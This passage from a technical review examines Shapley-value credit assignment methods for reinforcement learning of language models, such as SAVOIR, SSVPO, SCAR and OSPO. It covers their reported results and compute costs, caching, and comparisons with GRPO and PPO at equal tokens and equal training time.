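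Feng and colleagues also tested the two parts of the method separately on the hard scenarios with GPT-4o. Sotopia-RL scored 6.68. Rewarding each utterance by the value of the coalition containing only that utterance gave 6.89, Shapley values without simulated endings gave 6.96, and the full method gave 7.18. The 6.96 is difficult to interpret because, according to the paper, this version uses the finished dialogue's grade as the value of a coalition. If every coalition had that same value, all utterances would get the same Shapley value, so the experiment must have used something else.

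Five human experts compared the two reward models on the 14 hard scenarios. They considered SAVOIR's division of credit fairer in 67.1% of judgments and Sotopia-RL's in 15.7%. This supports SAVOIR's division of credit more directly than the dialogue grades do, but the experts agreed only moderately with each other.

Feng and colleagues acknowledge that the policy does worse against stronger partners and that they tested it only in English. Its goal score was 17.8% lower against Gemini 3 Pro than against Claude Sonnet 4.5.

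### Steps of a mathematical solution

*SSVPO* (Li, Cao and colleagues, 2026) assigns credit to the steps of a mathematical solution. It models building a solution as an insertion process, in which steps can join a chain in a different order from the one the policy used. A step's sequential Shapley value measures its marginal contribution across these alternative chains. The paper uses this value as a baseline for the advantage, shows that this is consistent with PPO, and shortens solutions by identifying steps with zero credit.

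Reordering the steps in a chain changes the game because the chain can lose its value. *Order-sensitive Shapley Values for Evaluating Conceptual Soundness of NLP Models* (2022) handles a related problem by using two players for each word, one for its presence and one for its being in the right position. This separates the two effects but doubles the number of players, so ten steps would have about a million coalitions instead of 1,024.

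Another difficulty is that an answer checker can't grade a chain that hasn't reached an answer. The usual solution is to let the policy finish the chain several times and use the proportion of correct answers as the chain's value. *VinePPO*, one of Li and colleagues' baselines, does this for the beginnings of solutions. The average result replaces the prediction of PPO's critic, as Zhang's survey of credit assignment explains. *Segment Policy Optimization* (2025), another baseline, makes similar estimates for longer segments. The same procedure could score any selection of steps in any order.

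But completing chains in this way can give the last step too much credit. Suppose Ana buys four pens at $3 each, pays with a $20 bill, and wants to know her change. The solution has two steps:

- a: "The pens cost 4 × 3 = 12 dollars."
- b: "The change is 20 − 12 = 8 dollars."

Suppose a weak policy finds the answer 50% of the time without help and 80% of the time after step a. Step b contains the answer, so the policy can copy it and is always right, with or without step a. The ordinary Shapley values are then 0.15 for a and 0.35 for b. In writing order, the shares would be 0.30 and 0.20. Step a loses half its credit, as "Blot" did in the cold water example. The same would happen to the early steps of a longer solution whenever the last step contains the answer.

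Zero credit is also an imperfect test for unnecessary steps, since a repeated step shares credit with its copy. Sampling makes the test even less certain. If the policy succeeds 80% of the time with or without a step, and each rate is estimated from eight continuations, the difference between the estimates has a standard error of 0.2.

*Unlocking the Power of Multi-Agent LLM for Reasoning* (2025) trains one agent to plan and another to carry out the reasoning. To credit a step, it finds steps with a similar meaning across the sampled solutions, measures how much each one influences the next step, and averages the results. The paper calls this measure "Shapley-inspired", but it uses no coalitions, and the averages need not add up to the reward.

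Li and colleagues report that SSVPO outperformed VinePPO, Segment Policy Optimization and three methods that use only the final reward (RLOO, GRPO and DAPO) across seven benchmarks. Accuracy rose by up to 11.6%, token use fell by up to 18.1%, and reasoning efficiency improved by a factor of up to 1.6 over what they call vanilla methods. These are the largest gains, so typical ones may be considerably smaller.

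### Whether partial coalitions are natural inputs

Of the three systems, only ShapE-GRPO always gives its reward function natural inputs, because the function scores each complete candidate separately and never scores a coalition as a whole. In SAVOIR, the grader scores a dialogue that ends properly but may begin incoherently. For reasoning steps, an answer checker evaluates only the final answer, so a strange order of steps can't make it misgrade that answer.

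However, when the policy completes a partial chain or dialogue, it has to read the strange text instead. If step b comes before step a, the number 12 appears before anything explains it. A low success rate could then mean that a step is missing, or only that the policy handles disordered text badly. To test this, one could remove the final answer from correct solutions and give the policy all the remaining steps, once in their original order and once rearranged. Any drop in its success rate on the rearranged steps would show how much of a step's credit could come from the disorder.

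## The cost of computing attributions during training

Ordinary PPO and GRPO score each response once. Shapley attributions need dozens to thousands of scores per response, in every update of the run. The cost of these scores in one update is

responses × reward calls per response × cost of one call

In the SCAR experiments on summaries, Cao and colleagues used 64 responses per update. Attributing a summary's score to ten spans in a balanced partition tree takes 76 reward calls, so each update would take 4,864 calls instead of 64.

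### Reward calls and the rest of the update

By a common rule of thumb, a language model performs about two arithmetic operations per parameter for every token it reads. This is a forward pass. A gradient step takes about three times as many, because the program runs the model forward and then works backward through it. If the policy, reference model, critic and reward model are all the same size, one PPO update costs roughly this much per response:

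| Part of the update | Cost in forward passes |
|---|---|
| Generating the response | 1 |
| Reference model, critic and reward model | 3 |
| Gradient steps for policy and critic | 6 |
| Total | 10 |

Using 76 reward calls instead of one raises the total from 10 to 85 forward passes. The relative increase is smaller if PPO reuses each batch. With four gradient steps per batch, the attributions raise the total from 28 to 103. A small reward model also reduces the added compute. In SCAR's instruction task, the policy was more than twice as large as the reward model, so a reward call took less than half as much compute as a forward pass through the policy.

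Running time isn't exactly proportional to these counts. A reward call usually takes much less time than generating the same text, because generating one token at a time leaves much of a GPU idle unless the policy generates many responses at once.

### How many calls each method needs

These counts are arithmetic, not measurements. They include the empty and full responses.

| Method | 53-token summary | 500-token answer |
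|---|---|---|
| Exact Shapley values, tokens | 9 × 10^15 | 3 × 10^150 |
| Permutation sampling, 100 orders of tokens | 5,202 | 49,902 |
| Permutation sampling, 10 orders of tokens | 522 | 4,992 |
| Balanced partition tree, tokens | 2,028 | 168,620 |
| Runs of up to 8 neighboring tokens | 398 | 3,974 |
| Exact Shapley values, ten spans | 1,024 | 1,024 |
| Balanced partition tree, ten spans | 76 | 76 |
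| Runs of up to 8 neighboring spans | 54 | 54 |

The partition tree needs fewer calls than 100 random orders for the summary, but more than three times as many for the long answer. This is because its number of calls grows with the square of the length, while the number for a fixed set of orders grows linearly. A developer who wants token-level credit for long answers should therefore prefer sampling, or limit the width of the runs.

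With ten spans, the summary and the long answer take the same number of reward model calls, but the answer's spans are coarser. Each span covers about five tokens in the summary and 50 in the answer, which is a long sentence or two. Keeping spans at five tokens would mean 100 players in the answer, and the number of calls would rise again.

Each call also takes more compute when the response is longer. Koo and colleagues give their method an upper bound of N × k² × F(k) for N responses, where k is the length of the text and F(k) is the compute for one forward pass. Since F(k) grows at least in proportion to k, doubling the length multiplies this bound by eight or more. Going from 53 to 500 tokens multiplies the number of calls in the partition tree by 83 and the text in each call by more than nine, so the total compute grows almost 800-fold if the prompt is short.

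### Batching and caching

Coalition scores don't depend on each other, so a GPU can compute many at once. Permutation sampling suits this well because a program can draw all the orders before scoring anything. Replacing missing words with blanks keeps the texts roughly the same length, so they need little padding. Once the GPU is fully occupied, batching more calls together no longer helps, and doubling the number of calls doubles the time. Running the reward model on separate GPUs lets it score one batch while the policy generates the next, which may shorten the run but doesn't reduce the GPU hours.

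In a model that processes text from left to right, the internal state at each token depends only on the text up to that point. A program can therefore process the prompt once, cache the result, and reuse it for every coalition. This reduces the number of tokens processed per coalition by 85% for a 300-token Reddit post with a 53-token summary, but by only 4% for a 20-token question with a 500-token answer.

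The response offers much less to reuse. If a coalition leaves out the second word, the stored states are wrong from that word onward, and the reward model has to process the rest again. If each token is present in a random coalition with probability one half, the stored states of the full response are valid for only one token on average before the first gap. Coalitions can also share beginnings with each other, but reusing every shared beginning among 2,000 random coalitions would save only about ten tokens of each 53-token summary.

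Runs of neighboring words make much better use of the cache, if the program deletes the missing words instead of blanking them. "Like apples" extends "like" by one word, so scoring it requires reading only one new token and an end marker. Scoring all 396 runs of up to eight tokens in a 53-token summary would require reading about 800 tokens after the post, as many as in 15 complete summaries. Assigning credit in writing order reuses the cache most, because every coalition is a prefix of the same text.

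### Evaluation caps in the SHAP package

SHAP's partition method limits the number of model evaluations, to 500 by default. It splits the groups with the largest effects first. When it reaches the limit, it divides each remaining group's value equally among its tokens. The attributions still add up to the same total, so the limit doesn't affect the efficiency property, but the method doesn't assess tokens in an unsplit group individually. A full tree for a 53-token summary needs 2,028 evaluations, so the default would stop it after about a quarter of them.

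Capping the number of evaluations makes the compute required predictable, but it makes attributions for long responses less detailed. For a 500-token response, 500 evaluations cover 0.3% of the full tree. The method may still find a single very harmful phrase because it follows the largest effects, but credit would be divided evenly among the tokens in most of the response.

### Measured run times

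Training with SCAR on summaries for 1,000 steps took 48 hours on one A100 GPU with tokens as players and 7 hours with phrases. The policy and the reward model had 1 billion parameters each. If each step covers one batch of 64 summaries, this is 2.7 seconds per summary for tokens and 0.4 for phrases, including generation and the gradient step.

Cao and colleagues don't report how many reward calls these runs made, but the running times provide some evidence. If a post and its summary total 350 tokens, scoring all 2,028 coalitions of the full tree without caching takes about 1,400 trillion operations. An A100 performs at most 312 trillion per second at the precision commonly used for language models, so the scoring alone would take at least 4.5 seconds. The measured time was 2.7 seconds, which suggests that the program either stopped early or reused its work on the post. With SHAP's default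 cap of 500 evaluations, the minimum would be 1.1 seconds, well below the measured time. If the program did stop early, tokens within some small groups may have received equal shares.

Cao and colleagues also plotted reward against GPU hours. Token-level SCAR lagged behind attention-based credit, but phrase-level SCAR reached higher rewards than the baselines in the same GPU time. This is the most direct evidence that Shapley attributions can improve training enough to justify their extra computation, but it comes from one run per method, on short texts. The plotted reward is also the reward model's score, which rose far more than the judge's win rates did.

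Koo and colleagues timed reward model inference with and without their explanation methods, varying the batch size and the response length. They plot the times but don't give the numbers in the text. They didn't time generation or the gradient step, so the results don't show how much longer a whole PPO run takes. Searching for the best weights also takes computation, and they estimate that the search and the final run together go through the training data at most twice, compared with once for ordinary PPO.

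Nath and colleagues provide the most informative timing comparison with GRPO. Their method, Owen-Shapley Policy Optimization (OSPO), trains a policy to write better product searches and divides the reward for each search among its phrases. A typical query has five to eight phrases, so with runs of up to eight neighboring phrases, there are 16 to 37 coalitions, including the empty one. Each coalition needs a product search instead of a call to a large reward model. Training a 7-billion-parameter policy for 2,000 steps took about 24 hours on eight H200 GPUs, 1.6 times as long as GRPO.

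The paper also reports an overhead of 5.8% per step and calls the two figures consistent. But making every step 5.8% longer would lengthen the whole run by 5.8%, not 60%. The smaller figure may cover only part of the additional work, so a factor of 1.6 is safer for planning. Nath and colleagues warn that the overhead is more noticeable with slower reward models, such as the one they used to score summaries of shoppers' preferences.

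### Does faster learning repay the cost?

When Nath and colleagues trained policies to search for fashion products, OSPO reached a ranking quality of 85% in about 400 steps, while GRPO needed more than 800. OSPO therefore saves time as long as each of its steps takes less than twice as long as a GRPO step. If each OSPO step takes 1.6 times as long, 400 of them take as long as 640 GRPO steps, which reduces OSPO's advantage from a factor of two to about 1.25.

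That paper compares final scores after equal numbers of steps, so GRPO got less computing time. In the 24 hours that OSPO took, GRPO could have run for 3,200 steps. More steps might not have helped, since GRPO's results on test queries had already collapsed between steps 400 and 750. However, a better-tuned GRPO run might have avoided the collapse and would be a fairer comparison.

Singh, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Are Dense Rewards Worth Their Tokens in GRPO?*, examined the same question for methods that credit parts of a response using sampled continuations or critics. They trained six small models on math problems, in 1,668 runs, and compared each method with GRPO at equal numbers of generated tokens and at equal training time. They did not test Shapley values.

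Their main test used a Monte Carlo reward, which, like VinePPO, values a partial solution by how often the policy finishes it correctly. They cut each solution at five fixed positions, sampled four continuations from each cut, and credited each of the six segments with the change in value across it, in addition to GRPO's usual advantage. After the same number of updates, Qwen2.5-1.5B scored 1.5 percentage points higher with this credit, assigned in writing order, than with ordinary GRPO. But the continuations made up 91% of all generated tokens. With the same token budget, training ran for 50 updates with the Monte Carlo reward and 584 with GRPO, and the Monte Carlo model ended 14.3 points lower.

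Comparing the methods by token count overstates the Monte Carlo reward's disadvantage against GRPO, because the program generates continuations in large batches and never trains on them. Using the same token budget took 0.14 hours on an H200 with the Monte Carlo reward and 0.43 hours with GRPO, which spent 61% of its time on gradient steps. At equal training time, the Monte Carlo reward was still 7.8 points behind GRPO.

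Singh and colleagues also tried fewer continuations, and a critic that predicts the value of a partial solution from the policy's internal state. These are the differences from ordinary GRPO, in percentage points:

| Source of credit | Equal tokens | Equal training time |
|---|---|---|
| Four continuations per cut | −14.3 | −7.8 |
| Two continuations per cut | −11.2 | −5.1 |
| One continuation per cut | −6.8 | −2.2 |
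| Critic, credit for changes in its prediction | −0.4 | −1.2 |
| Critic, prediction subtracted as a baseline | +0.7 | −0.7 |

They had fixed the main comparisons at equal tokens in advance, but the equal-time comparisons in this table were exploratory and stopped early for the faster methods. In a separate experiment with longer solutions, they gave every method as much time as GRPO needed for its full token budget. The Monte Carlo reward trailed by 3.3 points with four continuations per cut and by 1.1 points with one, though the smaller gap could be due to chance.

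### What carries over to Shapley values

The token results don't apply to SCAR, because scoring coalitions generates no text. A comparison at equal numbers of generated tokens would leave out the computation for its attributions, however many reward calls they took. GPU time is the right measure for SCAR, and the critics are the closest comparison. They generated no additional tokens either, but fitting them added 23 to 24% to the training time, which turned a lead of 0.7 points into a deficit of the same size. Shapley attributions will often add more than that, so they need a larger gain per update to compensate.

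The token results apply even more strongly to methods that have the policy complete each coalition. Six segments have 64 coalitions. The complete solution needs no continuation, but the other 63 coalitions would take 252 continuations at four each, compared with 20 for the Monte Carlo reward. SAVOIR does this computation only once, before reinforcement learning, to train its reward model. SSVPO's players are reasoning steps, so its comparisons with GRPO would be more convincing at equal training time.

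The size of the losses doesn't carry over to SCAR. The Monte Carlo reward's lead of 1.5 points per update did little to offset its extra computation, whereas SCAR had a large lead on summaries, as measured by the reward model's score. The result also depends on the training recipe and the method used for comparison. Singh and colleagues note that VinePPO, which samples nine continuations at every reasoning step, reached PPO's best accuracy in as little as a third of the time. Their own experiments adapted such methods instead of reproducing them, and used models with at most 4 billion parameters.

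The study's warning about baselines applies to SCAR. Another part of the study used training problems that the policy was predicted to solve about half the time. Selecting them took one forward pass per candidate problem, made the runs 9 to 14% longer, and improved accuracy by 1.7 points on Qwen3-0.6B at equal tokens. Most of the gain was an early lead, which in a later experiment shrank from 1.9 points to 0.5 when training ran twice as long. In that experiment, ordinary GRPO with double the learning rate did as well as the selection method.

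Faster learning is also a large part of the case for SCAR, but Cao and colleagues used the same PPO settings for every method. A higher learning rate might have produced some of the same speedup with the terminal reward alone, without any additional reward calls. One could test this by tuning the learning rate separately for the terminal reward, the uniform division and phrase-level SCAR, giving each the same GPU hours, and repeating the runs with several random seeds.
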